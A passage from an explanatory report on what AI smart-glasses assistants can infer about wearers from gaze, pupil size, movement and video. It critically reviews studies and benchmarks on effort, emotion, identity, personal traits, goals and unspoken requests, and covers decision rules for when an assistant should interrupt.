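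| F1 score, % | EGTEA Gaze+ (cooking) | Ego4D (varied activities) | EgoExo4D (daily and skilled activities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 21.3 | 26.5 | 46.1 |
| Usual gaze locations | 26.4 | 31.9 | 59.8 |
| ARGaze | 44.5 | 41.8 | 70.6 |

The 70.6 is only about 11 points better than a method that never examines the picture, even though it looks like the best result. People in those recordings mostly looked at the same part of the view. The cooking videos are stronger evidence that the model learned something about what people attend to, because the gap there is 18 points.

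*How Much Future Helps?* describes ECOGaze, a later model from the same team, which scored 45.9 on the cooking videos and 42.7 on Ego4D. Its precision on the cooking videos was 36.7%, so nearly two-thirds of the area it marked lay outside the true gaze region. None of these scores converts directly into degrees, so they cannot be compared directly with the 3.5-degree error of Aria's eye cameras.

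During training, one branch of ECOGaze received some of the video that came next, and a second branch, the one later tested, learned to match its outputs. Two to three seconds of future video helped most, which fits the idea that people look at what they will soon use. The benefit was small, though, at 1.2 points on the cooking videos and 2 points on Ego4D. On the cooking videos, five seconds of future video scored only half a point below the best setting, so the exact length may mean little.

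ARGaze doesn't depend entirely on seeing the wearer's hands. It scored 44.6 on cooking frames with visible hands and 43.7 on frames without them. It also held up in a small trial outside the standard datasets, in which people tidied a desk, read and made coffee while wearing a headset with a separate eye tracker to check the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, ARGaze scored 0.47 in this trial. An older model, GLC, scored 0.04, roughly a tenth of its result on the cooking videos, so the new equipment or setting may have suited it particularly badly.

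ECOGaze had trouble when the wearer was still searching for something, when a quick turn of the head blurred the picture, and when several plausible objects were close together. All three may happen when a shopper chooses from a crowded shelf. For now, an operator that relied on the outward camera would get its worst gaze estimates in shops, one of the places where accurate estimates could make it the most money.

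Estimated gaze is also limited by the video it comes from, which the operator already has. A better model could make the evidence in that video easier to use but could not add to it. Suppose a wearer reaches for the oat milk while glancing at the price of the almond milk. An eye camera could record the glance. Software working only from video of the shelf and the outstretched hand would probably place the gaze on the oat milk, and the operator would not learn that the wearer was wavering.

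## What the same signals reveal about mental states and lasting traits

A wearer who hesitates between two cartons of milk may be tired, confused by the labels or careful with money by nature. An operator that knew the reason could choose a better moment to speak or a more tempting offer. Tiredness, confusion, effort, interest and emotion are mental states, which pass within minutes or hours. Traits last for years and include a person's identity, health, personality, sexual interests and age, which changes slowly enough to count as a trait.

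An assistant can detect a state only while it lasts, but it can collect evidence of a trait for months. Researchers have also studied the two to very different extents. In *SoK*, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of movement data from headsets, including eye movements. Of the 62 papers in which researchers tested what someone could infer from the data, 49 covered recognising individuals, 7 covered thoughts or emotions, and only 3 covered behaviour, intentions or preferences. There is therefore least evidence on matters such as product interest, which an advertiser would most like to know about.

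### Why pupils widen with effort

The locus coeruleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that helps to control alertness, becomes more active with mental effort. *A Recurrent Neural Network for Attenuating Non-cognitive Components of Pupil Dynamics* describes a link between this activity and a wider pupil. In 1966 Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty reported that people's pupils widened as they memorised a string of digits, and widened more for longer strings.

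Later researchers disagreed about whether the pupil responds to how hard a task is or to how hard the person is trying. *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks*, a review, distinguishes between the two. When a student gives up on a difficult problem, for example, the effort stops but the problem is as hard as before. Pupils may also stop widening, or even shrink, when a task is too much for someone who is still trying, according to *Does conflict help or hurt cognitive control?*. A moderately wide pupil could therefore mean that a person is coping well or is overwhelmed, and an assistant should respond very differently in each case.

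Preparing to move also widens the pupil. *Pupil dilation reflects effortful action invigoration in overcoming aversive Pavlovian biases* discusses experiments in which people had to either press a button or hold back. Their pupils widened less when they held back than when they pressed, even though holding back takes mental effort. A wearer whose pupils widen in the kitchen may be puzzling over a recipe or about to lift a heavy pan.

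Light causes the largest errors because it changes the pupil far more than effort does. Subtracting the effect of light may not be enough. *Luminance effects on pupil dilation in speech-in-noise recognition* reports that the brightness of the room also changed the size of the effort response itself, so the same difficult conversation could produce a different response in a dim restaurant and a bright office. Fatigue changes the measurements more slowly, since tired people tend to have smaller pupils and blink differently. If an experimenter always puts the hardest task last, a program may appear to detect effort when it has learned to detect tiredness.

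### A test of mental effort in smart glasses

*GazeMind* (2026), by researchers at Meta and two other institutions, describes a system that estimates effort from gaze so that an assistant could, for example, hold back notifications while the wearer is busy. The researchers recorded 152 people wearing Aria research glasses during a reading task with reasoning problems, a fast card game and a listening task. Participants reported their level of effort every 15 to 30 seconds, and the researchers sorted the answers into low, moderate and high.

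For each five-second stretch, the system turns blinks, pupil size, fixations and saccades into a small table of numbers. It gives this table to a language model, GPT-4o, along with three kinds of help:

- rules for how gaze relates to effort in the task at hand
- a profile of the wearer's usual eye behaviour, from about five minutes of the listening task
- three similar stretches from other people, with the effort those people reported

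The system chose the right level 62.7% of the time for 46 people whose data it had not used before. Guessing evenly among the three levels would score 33%, and the nine other methods scored between 33% and 40%. Without any of the three kinds of help, GPT-4o scored 39.6%. The rules raised this to 45.3%, the profile raised it to 49.1%, and the examples from other people accounted for the rest of the gain.

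The rules matter because gaze can change in opposite directions in different tasks. In the reading task, people made relatively fewer saccades when they were working harder, but in the card game they made more. An assistant that misjudged what the wearer was doing could mistake high effort for low effort, or the reverse. It would probably also need labelled examples from cooking, driving and other things people do while wearing the glasses. Even in the card game, some of what the system detected may not have been effort. The hard rounds included distracting voices and the easy ones had no competing player, so people may have looked around more because there was more going on.

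Part of the remaining error may come from the participants' reports. They rated their effort as low in 71% of the easy trials but as high in only 45% of the hard ones. Either many people did not find the hard trials very hard, or they struggled to rate their own effort. The quality of these ratings limits how well any gaze system can score when tested against them.

### Wandering thoughts

People's thoughts drift during roughly 30% of the time they spend studying, according to research cited in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own benchmark covers 14 datasets, five of which include eye tracking. Participants reported when their attention had drifted, either on their own initiative or when prompted. Bodonhelyi and colleagues trained 13 kinds of model and tested them on people who were not in the training data.

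One of their measures, AUC, is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random moment of mind-wandering than to a random moment of attention, so chance level is 50%. For people watching lectures in a laboratory, with an eye tracker that took 1,000 measurements a second, the best model reached 67.5%. Three datasets came from people's homes, at least two of them recorded with ordinary webcams. The best models there scored 62%, 51% and 48%, the last two close to chance. Eye cameras inside a headset should do better than a webcam, but they would also have to work while the wearer walks around.

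F1 scores can make these results look better than they are. The laboratory model had an F1 of 66%. But participants were mind-wandering in about 47% of the samples, so a program that labeled every sample as mind-wandering would have scored about 64%.

Scores are also much higher when researchers train and test a detector on the same people. On one set of brain recordings, the original researchers reported an AUC of 88% this way, while Bodonhelyi and colleagues got 59% on new people. Bodonhelyi's group rightly treats the higher figure as a poor guide to how well a detector would work on new people. But an operator may have months of data from the same wearer, and if it could also get that wearer to report enough lapses of attention, a detector trained on that person might do better than 59%.

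### Emotions, and what the wearer was doing

In *egoEMOTION* (Jammot, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 43 people aged 19 to 29 wore Aria glasses in an office. They watched nine short video clips, then did seven activities that included painting, playing a horror game, eating unpleasant jelly beans and writing a letter to someone they had lost. After each one, they divided 100% among eight emotions and "neutral". The software's task was to predict the strongest emotion for people whose data it had not been trained on.

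A model that inferred emotions from all the glasses' signals reached an average F1 of 0.46, against 0.11 for random guessing. It did best on disgust, at 0.65, and failed on excitement, at 0.12. The motion sensor alone reached 0.44, so the eye cameras added little to it. Pupil size alone reached 0.34.

The motion sensor may have scored high because the software was recognising activities rather than emotions. Someone eating a jelly bean moves differently from someone painting, and if most people feel disgust at the jelly beans, a program that recognises chewing will usually get the emotion right. Jammot and colleagues reply that the motion sensor predicted emotion better during the video clips, when everyone was doing the same thing. That is a good reply, but it doesn't settle the matter, since a program could also learn how people move during a particular clip. The brightness of the eye cameras'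 pictures also scored 0.34, and light from the screen may explain some of that.

This may make little difference to an operator. Guessing that a wearer enjoys painting, assuming that most people do, can be useful even if nothing has measured that wearer's feelings. But the guess would be wrong for a wearer who hates painting, and the eye and motion sensors are supposed to reveal how that individual feels.

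None of these experiments tested whether gaze can distinguish interest from confusion. A shopper who stares at the back of a packet could be interested, confused or having trouble reading the small print.

### Recognising a person by their movements

Identity is the trait with the strongest evidence. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) used recordings from Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks with a virtual sword in each hand. Players had uploaded the recordings to a public leaderboard, so the data came from ordinary homes and more than 20 types of device. After training on about five minutes of data per person, the software could pick the right player out of 55,541 with 94.3% accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movement. Accuracy was 73.2% with ten seconds and 48.5% with two, compared with about 0.002%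 for random guessing.

Body size explains some of this. The headset's greatest height and the reach of the arms were among the most useful measurements. Nair and colleagues estimate that the top eight measurements, nearly all related to body size, carried about 12 bits of information, enough to tell apart roughly 4,000 people (2¹²). Identifying one player among 55,541 takes nearly 16 bits, so the software also had to learn how people moved. Practice made players easier to recognise, probably because their swings became more consistent. Among those with at least 100 recordings, accuracy was above 99.5%.

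Nair and colleagues' result came from a block-slicing game, and they could not say whether it would hold for other applications. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) reports accuracy above 80% in four commercial applications, and about 98% in two of them. However, those figures combine movement with the device's internet traffic, and the traffic alone gave about 80%.

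*Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) is a better comparison with everyday use. The researchers followed 183 students through up to eight weekly classes in virtual reality, where the students mostly talked and built things. They removed the head's position from the data and kept only speeds and accelerations, which leaves out the most direct measure of height. Software trained on the first six weeks recognised a student in the last two weeks 49% of the time from about five minutes of movement, and 78% of the time from two sessions of about 25 minutes. Random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time. When training and test data came from the same sessions, accuracy reached 100%.

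When Miller and colleagues also trained on one week of data at a time, the AUC fell from an estimated 86% after one week to 74% after seven, so the way a person moves identifies them less permanently than a fingerprint does. But an operator could keep its record of a person current by retraining on each new week of data.

Recognizing people by their movement would be harder with ordinary smart glasses, which have no hand controllers and whose motion sensor does not directly measure the head's height above the floor. The operator of the glasses also has less need to do this, since the wearer has usually logged in. Recognition by movement matters more when someone else receives a recording without a name or wants to link one person's activity across several accounts.

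### Guessing age, income and health

A second study of Beat Saber players, *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 1,006 people and tried to predict 50 of their answers from head and hand movement. Each prediction was a choice between two groups of equal size, such as older and younger players, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The software first made predictions from single recordings, using the opening 1,024 frames, or roughly 7 to 17 seconds. It then averaged its predictions over 100 recordings of the same person.

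| Attribute | Correct from one recording, % | Correct from 100 recordings, % |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 76.5 | 86.7 |
| Age | 64.9 | 78.3 |
| Ethnicity | 59.7 | 70.0 |
| Income | 55.0 | 68.8 |
| Sex | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| Any mental disability | 52.6 | 63.0 |
| Colour blindness | 50.4 | 52.0 |

For 41 of the 50 attributes, the per-person result passed the usual statistical test, meaning that guessing alone had less than a 5% chance of doing as well. If movement carried no information about any of the attributes, only two or three should pass by luck, so it does carry information about many of them. But a result can pass this test and still be nearly useless for judging an individual, as with political orientation, which passed with 58% accuracy.

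The two groups were also easier to tell apart than people in general, because for measurements such as height, Nair and colleagues usually left out people in the middle and compared the two ends. Some predictions were probably indirect. Marital status, for instance, may have been predictable only because married players tend to be older. Income may have been predictable from equipment, since the software could tell groups of headsets apart 77% of the time and better-paid people may buy more expensive ones. An operator could still use such guesses, but they would go wrong for unmarried 50-year-olds and for anyone who had borrowed a headset.

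### What gaze alone might give away

The best-known list of what eye tracking could reveal is in *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* (Kröger, Lutz and Müller, 2020). Based on earlier research, it includes identity, age, gender, ethnicity, body weight, personality, drug habits, emotions, skills, fears, sexual preferences and various illnesses. In a discussion of generative AI, *From Gaze to Data* (2025) makes a similar claim about thoughts, emotions and medical conditions.

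The evidence for the items on the list varies widely in strength, and some of it comes from small laboratory samples. Nair and colleagues describe how Tricomi and colleagues inferred age and gender from eye, head and hand movements, but in only about 35 people. For emotion, Jammot and colleagues found just one earlier public dataset recorded with a mobile eye tracker. It covered 48 people under controlled conditions that, unlike everyday use, included a chin rest.

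In 2018, Sabrina Hoppe and colleagues predicted personality traits from the eye movements of people walking on a university campus. Jammot and colleagues tried this with their 43 participants, using software to classify each person as high or low on five traits. Predictions based on signals from the glasses scored 0.57 on average, against 0.53 for random guessing. The score was 0.70 for open-mindedness but 0.30 for agreeableness, which is worse than tossing a coin. With so few people, luck can easily move a score by 0.15 in either direction. The result provides little support for a link between gaze and personality, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

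Sexual interest is on the list too, but pupil size alone would be weak evidence of it. *A Recurrent Neural Network for Attenuating Non-cognitive Components of Pupil Dynamics* reports that pupils also widen with other kinds of emotional arousal and when someone sees a target they already know. A wearer whose pupils widen when she sees someone on a train may be attracted to that person, but she may also be startled or have spotted the friend she was looking for.

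A link between gaze and a trait can be real across a group and still say little about one member. Suppose a gaze measure has a correlation *r* with a personality score, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both follow the usual bell curve, someone who uses the measure to guess whether a person is above or below average will be right with this probability:

P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

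A correlation of 0.3, which many psychologists would consider worth publishing, gives correct predictions about 60% of the time. Being right 90% of the time would require a correlation of 0.95.

### Whether more data makes up for weak signals

Many of these inferences may work only in laboratories. Scores for detecting mind-wandering at home were near chance, and pupil size changes for many reasons besides mental effort. Recognising people by their movement is the clearest exception, since the Beat Saber players were at home using their own equipment.

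An operator isn't limited to one weak measurement, because it can record for months and combine several sensors. Longer recording does help with traits. The 100 recordings raised accuracy on age from 65% to 78%, and longer sessions made the students in Miller and colleagues' study much easier to recognise. But averaging removes only errors that vary from one recording to the next. If the 100 guesses about a player's age had been independent, a majority vote would have been right more than 99% of the time. The actual 78% suggests that the software kept making the same mistakes about the same people, which another hundred recordings would not correct. This may be because some older players move like younger ones.

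Long recording helps less with a passing state, because last month's data can show what is normal for the wearer but not whether she is confused now. The personal profile in *GazeMind* provided this kind of baseline and improved performance by about four percentage points.

Combining sensors has produced mixed results. Ibragimov and colleagues cite several studies in which two or more kinds of movement data worked better than one. But in the emotion experiment, using all the signals from the glasses raised the score by only 0.02 over the motion sensor alone, and adding sensors on the chest and fingers brought no further gain. The researchers who collected one dataset on mind-wandering got their best results by combining face video, gaze and bodily signals. When Bodonhelyi and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a different split between training and test participants, the combination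 did worse than face video alone. The dataset covers only 66 people, so the choice of test participants may have affected the results as much as the choice of sensors.

An operator may learn more about a wearer from the outward camera than from any of these combinations. If she injects insulin before breakfast, the video is much better evidence of diabetes than her pupils are, and the glasses need only that camera to record it.

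## How well AI models infer goals and requests

A multimodal model can use video of what a wearer is doing, such as injecting insulin, to infer her goal or the request she would make if she spoke. Researchers have published four tests of this since March 2025, and each includes a score for people answering the same kind of question.

| Test | What the model had to infer | Chance level, % | People, % | Best model, % |
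|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAGIBench | A goal from a script | 25 | 93 | 84 |
| EgoToM | A goal | 33 | nearly 90 | over 80 |
| EgoToM | A belief | 25 | 70 | about 50 |
| EgoToM | The next actions | 25 | 77 | about 50 |
| EgoGazeVQA | Where, when and why things happened, with gaze supplied | 20 | 84 | 66 |
| EgoIntrospect | An unspoken request | 25 | 79 | 65 |
| EgoIntrospect | An emotion | 11 | 79 | 62 |

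All of these are multiple-choice scores, and multiple choice makes the problem easier than the one an assistant faces.

### Picking a goal and naming one

For WAGIBench, Veerabadran and colleagues at Meta had 348 people in Aria glasses act out 165 short scripts. In one script, the participant drops something into a recycling bin and has a different item ready to recycle. The correct goal is to look up whether the second item is recyclable.

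The table's scores of 93% for people and 84% for the best model come from questions with similar wrong options, such as several different web searches. With dissimilar options, people scored 97% and the best model 91%. People answered questions about only 584 of the 3,477 clips. The researchers chose these clips because labellers agreed on them almost perfectly and because sight and sound were enough to infer the goal.

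Models did much worse when they had to name the goal themselves than when they answered multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1, the best of them, scored 88% on multiple choice across the full set of clips but averaged only 55% on the goals it generated. A language model graded each of these goals, giving 1 point if it was very relevant, half a point if it was borderline and nothing if it was irrelevant. The grading seems sound, since the grader agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

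Which score is more useful depends on what the operator wants to do. An assistant that offers help has to come up with the goal itself, so the 55% score is the better guide. An advertiser's task is closer to multiple choice, because it already has a list of products and only needs to pick the one that suits the moment. But 84% is probably too high an estimate for advertising, because a real list has more than four products and often none of them fits.

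Small models' scores fell most when they had to state the user's goal without a list of options. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 72% on multiple choice but only 25% when it had to write the goal itself. A model that runs on the glasses has to be small, so an operator that wants accurate inferences has another reason to send the video to its servers.

The models also received only the most informative parts of the recordings. Veerabadran and colleagues started with 264 hours of video, dropped footage that failed a quality review and kept only the parts that followed the script, which left 29 hours. An assistant in daily use would have to find the informative parts itself. The researchers assumed that the user starts every interaction, and they say that testing a system that also decides when to act would require a new dataset with more moments in which no help is needed.

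Some clips came with a transcript of the sound, the contents of the person's apps or a history of earlier recordings, and each of these helped on clips where it was relevant. App data helped less than sound, probably because most of it had nothing to do with the goal, though the largest models were fairly good at ignoring the irrelevant parts. A language model generated the app data for this test, but an operator that also runs the wearer's calendar, search and messages would have real data.

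### Goals, beliefs and next actions

Li and colleagues, also at Meta, built EgoToM from everyday videos in Ego4D, a public collection. They stopped each video just before the person moved on to something new, then asked about the person's goal, belief and next actions. For example, someone sewing might believe the thread is too thick for the needle's eye, and would then pick up scissors and trim it.

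Models did almost as well as people at inferring goals but much worse at inferring beliefs and next actions. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers wrote the answer options. The wrong goals were other goals the person might have had. The wrong beliefs and actions all fit the person's true goal, so a model that had identified only the goal could not rule any of them out. Choosing between them often requires a detail from minutes earlier. For example, a man who has checked the oil in his lawnmower and carried on is unlikely to think the oil is low.

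The human scores are less reliable than they look, because they come from four Meta staff who answered about 225 questions. Some clips also ran slightly too long and showed the start of the next action, which people may have noticed more often than the models did.

The models' scores may understate what similar models can do with some engineering. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) substantially improved the EgoToM results of openly available models, without retraining them, by adjusting their internal attention as they answered. This made the answers depend more on the video and less on patterns learned from text.

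Knowing a user's beliefs may be as useful to an operator as knowing their goals. If an operator knew that a shopper wrongly believed the larger packet was better value, it could correct her, or say nothing and sell her the larger packet.

### Guessing an unspoken request

EgoIntrospect comes closest to ordinary use because its 60 participants chose their own activities and labelled their own recordings. Each wore eye-tracking glasses, a watch, a wristband and a ring for two to four hours. Most were in their twenties, and 41 were Chinese. Wang and colleagues set aside 15 people's recordings for testing models.

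To test whether models could infer unspoken requests, the researchers took 289 moments when someone had asked the imagined assistant for something and silenced the request. Each model then chose among four possible requests. Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.3%, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus 59.9% and GPT-4o 39.1%. People scored 79.3%, probably on a small sample, since 23 right answers out of 29 would give that score.

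The test was easier than the real task in several ways. A label on the video marked when the person was speaking, so the model did not have to work out whether a request was coming. The clip also continued for 30 seconds after the request, and what people do next can reveal what they asked. Gemini wrote the wrong answer options and reworded the right one, which may have favoured Gemini models.

The requests may not have been entirely natural either. The instructions suggested at least 20 questions or commands per session, and at least 10 photos or videos, and advised participants to choose activities in which questions would come up. People who buy smart glasses probably make fewer requests.

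AI models can still choose an unsuitable tool when they are told what a person has asked for. Wang and colleagues gave models the person's request and had them choose from 33 tools, such as a map service or a web search. The best model made an acceptable choice 52.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for people.

The models were also poor at picking suggestions that a particular person would welcome. Participants had accepted about 9% of the computer-generated suggestions, or just over two of the roughly 26 for each stretch of recording. The researchers gave models one accepted suggestion and three rejected ones from the same stretch. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the accepted one 55.8% of the time, compared with 68% for people and 25% by chance.

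Two of the stronger models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, both got 411 of these 1,161 questions wrong, and in 296 of them they chose the same wrong suggestion. These matching errors seem to reflect a shared assumption about what people generally want more than random error. In one example, a person was trying an unfamiliar video game in a shop. Both models offered help choosing a game mode, but the person preferred a reminder of which key the shopkeeper had said was for jumping.

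### Predicting photos and emotions

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could predict when people would want to take a photo or record a video. They used 744 silent video clips, and the wearer had asked to record something in 253 of them. A program that always answered no would be right in the other 491, or 66.0%. The best model, InternVL3.5, scored 68.4%, and people scored 77%. Seventeen of the 22 model versions scored below 66.0%. LongVU scored exactly 66.0%, and its other results match those of a program that never answers yes.

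GPT-4o showed some ability that its accuracy of 68.1% doesn't reflect. Always answering no would be almost as accurate but would find none of the moments that people wanted to record. GPT-4o found 46% of them, and 56% of its yes answers were right. If people wanted to record only 1 in 100 moments, though, the same error rates would leave only about 2% of its yes answers right.

Results also varied widely between people. GPT-4o found 95% of one participant's moments and none of the moments of four others. InternVL3.5 did well on some of the people GPT-4o had failed on, but it found no moments for two participants, one of whom GPT-4o had also missed completely. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how exposed any one wearer is, because the same glasses could anticipate one person very well and another hardly at all.

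A model that can predict when someone will take a photo may be unable to identify what they want to photograph. In a second test, models used the video around each photo to choose which of four objects the person had wanted to capture. GPT-4o scored 24.9%, which is chance level. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the models, at 60.9%, although it had done worse on the first test than always answering no would have. People scored 83%. A high score on one of these tasks is therefore not evidence of a general ability to infer intentions.

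The emotion test had nine possible answers, so chance level was 11%. Joy was the right answer for 98 of the 281 moments, so a program that always answered "joy" would score 35%. The best model scored 62.3%, well above that but below the 78.6% that people scored on about a tenth of the moments. The test included only moments that the participant had marked as emotional. A model in daily use would also process long periods when the user felt no particular emotion, and this test doesn't measure how often it would report joy or stress during them.

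Measurements from the wristband and ring, such as heart rate and sweating, barely changed the models' scores. When the researchers gave them to Kimi K2.5 along with video, gaze and a transcript, its score fell from 56.6% to 56.2%. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose by less than a point. These general models had probably seen little such data in training, so a specialised system might use it better.

### When to interrupt

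A proactive assistant, one that offers help without being asked, also has to judge whether the wearer is open to it. Participants in EgoIntrospect marked when they would not want to be interrupted, such as when one person was listening to flute music. Wang and colleagues used these labels to make 269 clips, 60.2% of which were interruptible.

The most accurate model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, was right 66.9% of the time about whether a person was willing to be interrupted. An assistant that always interrupted would have scored 60.2%. Strangers who watched the clips scored 69.0%, but on only 29 of them, so the true human score could easily be 15 points higher or lower. They found the task hard too, which suggests that observers often can't see whether someone is willing to be interrupted.

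The kinds of error matter more than the totals. Qwen3-VL-8B would have interrupted in 67 of the 107 do-not-disturb clips. Kimi K2.5 would have interrupted in only 32, but would also have stayed silent in 76 of the 162 clips in which the person was open to suggestions. An operator can choose which of these mistakes its assistant makes more often, and one that earns money from suggestions has a reason to prefer unwanted interruptions.

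The 15 participants marked about seven hours as do-not-disturb, perhaps a sixth of everything they recorded. An assistant that always interrupted would therefore be right for about 84% of the recorded time. If an operator reported that its assistant judged interruptions with 84% accuracy in real use, the assistant might just be interrupting every time.

When the researchers showed Kimi K2.5 one moment in which the same person was open to interruption and one in which they were not, its accuracy rose from 59.9% to 68.3% on a slightly smaller set of clips. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 68.3%. An operator would have far more than two examples, because a wearer provides another each time they accept or dismiss a suggestion.

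### How much gaze adds

The strongest evidence that gaze data helps comes from EgoGazeVQA, the test in *In the Eye of MLLM*. It has 1,757 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, about 913 short video clips. The researchers gave models the gaze data as coordinates in the text, as red circles on the video frames or as a heat map that built up over the clip. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 60.5% without gaze data and 66.3% with the heat map, the format that helped it most.

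Many of the questions, however, are about gaze itself. For example, nobody could reliably say where the skillet is relative to the wearer's gaze without knowing where the wearer was looking. Questions about why someone did something, such as shuffling a pack of cards, are closer to intention. The best model could usually answer those without gaze, scoring 79.3%. Adding gaze raised its score to 84.3%, which is a useful gain but still below the 95.2% that people scored.

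The researchers also had the model estimate the wearer's gaze from the picture and use that estimate. This raised the overall score by one point, compared with nearly six for measured gaze, and slightly lowered the score on the cooking videos. With this method, everyday glasses without eye cameras can't get most of the benefit of measured gaze by estimating where the wearer is looking.

Training made more difference than gaze did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a tenth the size of the large model, improved from 54.0% to 69.5% after training on about 500 questions from the cooking videos. The test used other videos and supplied no gaze, yet the trained model scored higher than the large model did with measured gaze. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how the right answers tend to be worded, since a single family of models, Qwen2.5-VL, had drafted the questions. But the result suggests that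 an operator with a few hundred labelled examples could gain more from training on them than from adding eye cameras.

In EgoIntrospect, gaze improved performance on some tasks and hurt performance on others. Wang and colleagues ran two models on the same videos with and without a red circle marking where the wearer was looking.

| Accuracy, % | Kimi K2.5, no gaze | Kimi K2.5, gaze | Qwen3-VL-8B, no gaze | Qwen3-VL-8B, gaze |
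|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person would record | 44.2 | 63.6 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| Which object they would photograph | 32.6 | 29.3 | 55.4 | 52.5 |
| What they would request | 43.3 | 45.3 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| What emotion they felt | 53.4 | 52.7 | 30.3 | 31.3 |
| Whether to interrupt them | 60.2 | 58.0 | 66.5 | 61.7 |
| Which suggestion they would accept | 47.3 | 46.3 | 42.7 | 42.3 |

Gaze raised the score in only four of the twelve comparisons. Most of the changes were about three points or less, which could be due to chance with a few hundred questions. The large exception was the recording test, where gaze raised Kimi K2.5's score by 19 points, but the model still scored below the 66.0% it would have got by always answering no.

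Gaze may contain more information about what people want than the table suggests. In the interruption and suggestion tests, the models received only one picture per second, so they missed most fixations. In the photo test, the circle may have covered part of the object that the model had to recognise. General models have also had little training on gaze, unlike the specialised systems that predict which object a hand will reach for. The table is therefore better evidence of how these models use a red circle than of what an operator could learn with a model built for the purpose.

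Speech was more reliable. Adding a transcript of the surrounding talk, without the request itself, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on unspoken requests from 30.1% to 40.8% and Kimi K2.5's score on choosing suggestions from 46.3% to 54.8%. With models like these, a company whose everyday glasses have a camera and microphones can infer requests almost as well without eye tracking.

### What newer models can do

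All the models in these four tests came out before June 2026, and the ones in EgoToM are much older than that. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family on WAGIBench and EgoToM, so today's best models would probably beat many of the scores above.

*EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models in November 2026, but on a different kind of task. The camera wearer states a request, and the model has to work out from live first-person video what the wearer is referring to. In one task, a wearer making a snack asks the model to add the tortillas they are using to an online grocery cart. The camera shows only part of the packet. A few seconds later the wearer asks for a spread as well, and a later view may show that the model chose the wrong tortillas. The model passes only if the cart ends up with the right items in the right quantities, so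 random clicking would almost never succeed.

The researchers ran the same 200 tasks with full written instructions instead of the video, which shows how much of the difficulty comes from understanding the wearer's situation.

| Tasks completed, % | Live first-person video | Full written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.0 | 89.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.0 | 77.5 |

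GPT-6.1 Terra lost only 7 points when it had to rely on the video, while Kimi K2.6 lost more than 38. Kimi K2.6's predecessor scored 48.1% on unspoken requests in EgoIntrospect. If models that are better at using video to carry out requests are also better at inferring unspoken ones, GPT-6.1 Terra should score considerably higher than 48.1%, and perhaps higher than Gemini 3 Flash's 65.3%. But Chen and colleagues measured how well models carry out requests that people have made, and a model could be excellent at that and still be poor at guessing what someone who has said nothing would like.

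Even when the wearer stated a request, the models had trouble if the scene changed and the wearer did not mention the change. In 15 tasks, a later view showed that the model's first choice was wrong. The six models in the main comparison completed 50% of these tasks on average, compared with about 86% with written instructions. They also had trouble with references such as "the one on the left". They completed 56% of those tasks, compared with 94% with written instructions, although there were only 12 such tasks.

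Other tests from 2026 come closer to an assistant that runs all day. Chen and colleagues list EgoServe, which covers proactive help during continuous video, and ProactEgoMem, which covers what an assistant should capture and track as the video comes in. Such tests fit the second premise better than multiple-choice tests do, because the model has to determine when there is anything to infer.

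## Acting on an inferred intention before being asked

An assistant that has guessed what a wearer wants must still decide whether to speak. A reminder that the oven is on might keep someone's dinner from burning, but it would annoy someone who is using the oven to warm plates. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out a standard way to make this decision. The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that analysed email and offered to open the calendar when a message seemed to propose a meeting.

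### When an interruption is worth making

Horvitz considers four outcomes. The user either has the goal in question or does not, and in each case the program either acts or does nothing. He gives each outcome a utility, a number measuring how good it is for the user.

The decision depends on two differences between these numbers. The benefit, B, is how much better off a user who wants help is if the program acts. The cost, C, is how much worse off a user who doesn't want help is if it acts. If p is the probability that the user wants help, acting brings an average gain of pB and an average loss of (1 − p)C. The program should act when the gain is larger:

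pB > (1 − p)C

p(B + C) > C

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a welcome reminder saves a cook two minutes, and an unwanted one is as bad as losing 30 seconds. The assistant should then speak if it is more than 30 / (120 + 30), or 20%, sure that the reminder is welcome. If the cook is consoling a friend, an unwanted reminder might be as bad as losing two minutes, which raises the threshold to 50%. Horvitz likewise expects the threshold to rise when a user is concentrating on something else. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing help is then worse.

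The rule is hard to meet when the wearer seldom wants help. If only 1 in 12 alerts is right, as in the earlier example, speaking at every alert is worthwhile only if B is more than 11 times C. B may be that large compared with C for a gas ring left on, but probably not for a tea timer.

The assistant can also ask the user before acting. Suppose it suspects that the user wants more milk. The values below are in seconds saved or lost.

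| | Wearer wants milk | Wearer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Order it | +60 | −240 |
| Ask first | +50 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The assistant should do nothing when p is below 10 / 60, or about 17%, and ask when p is between that and about 96%. Ordering without asking is better only above 96%, because cancelling an unwanted order is so much trouble. But the survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) warns that frequent requests for confirmation can disrupt the task.

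### Putting numbers into the rule

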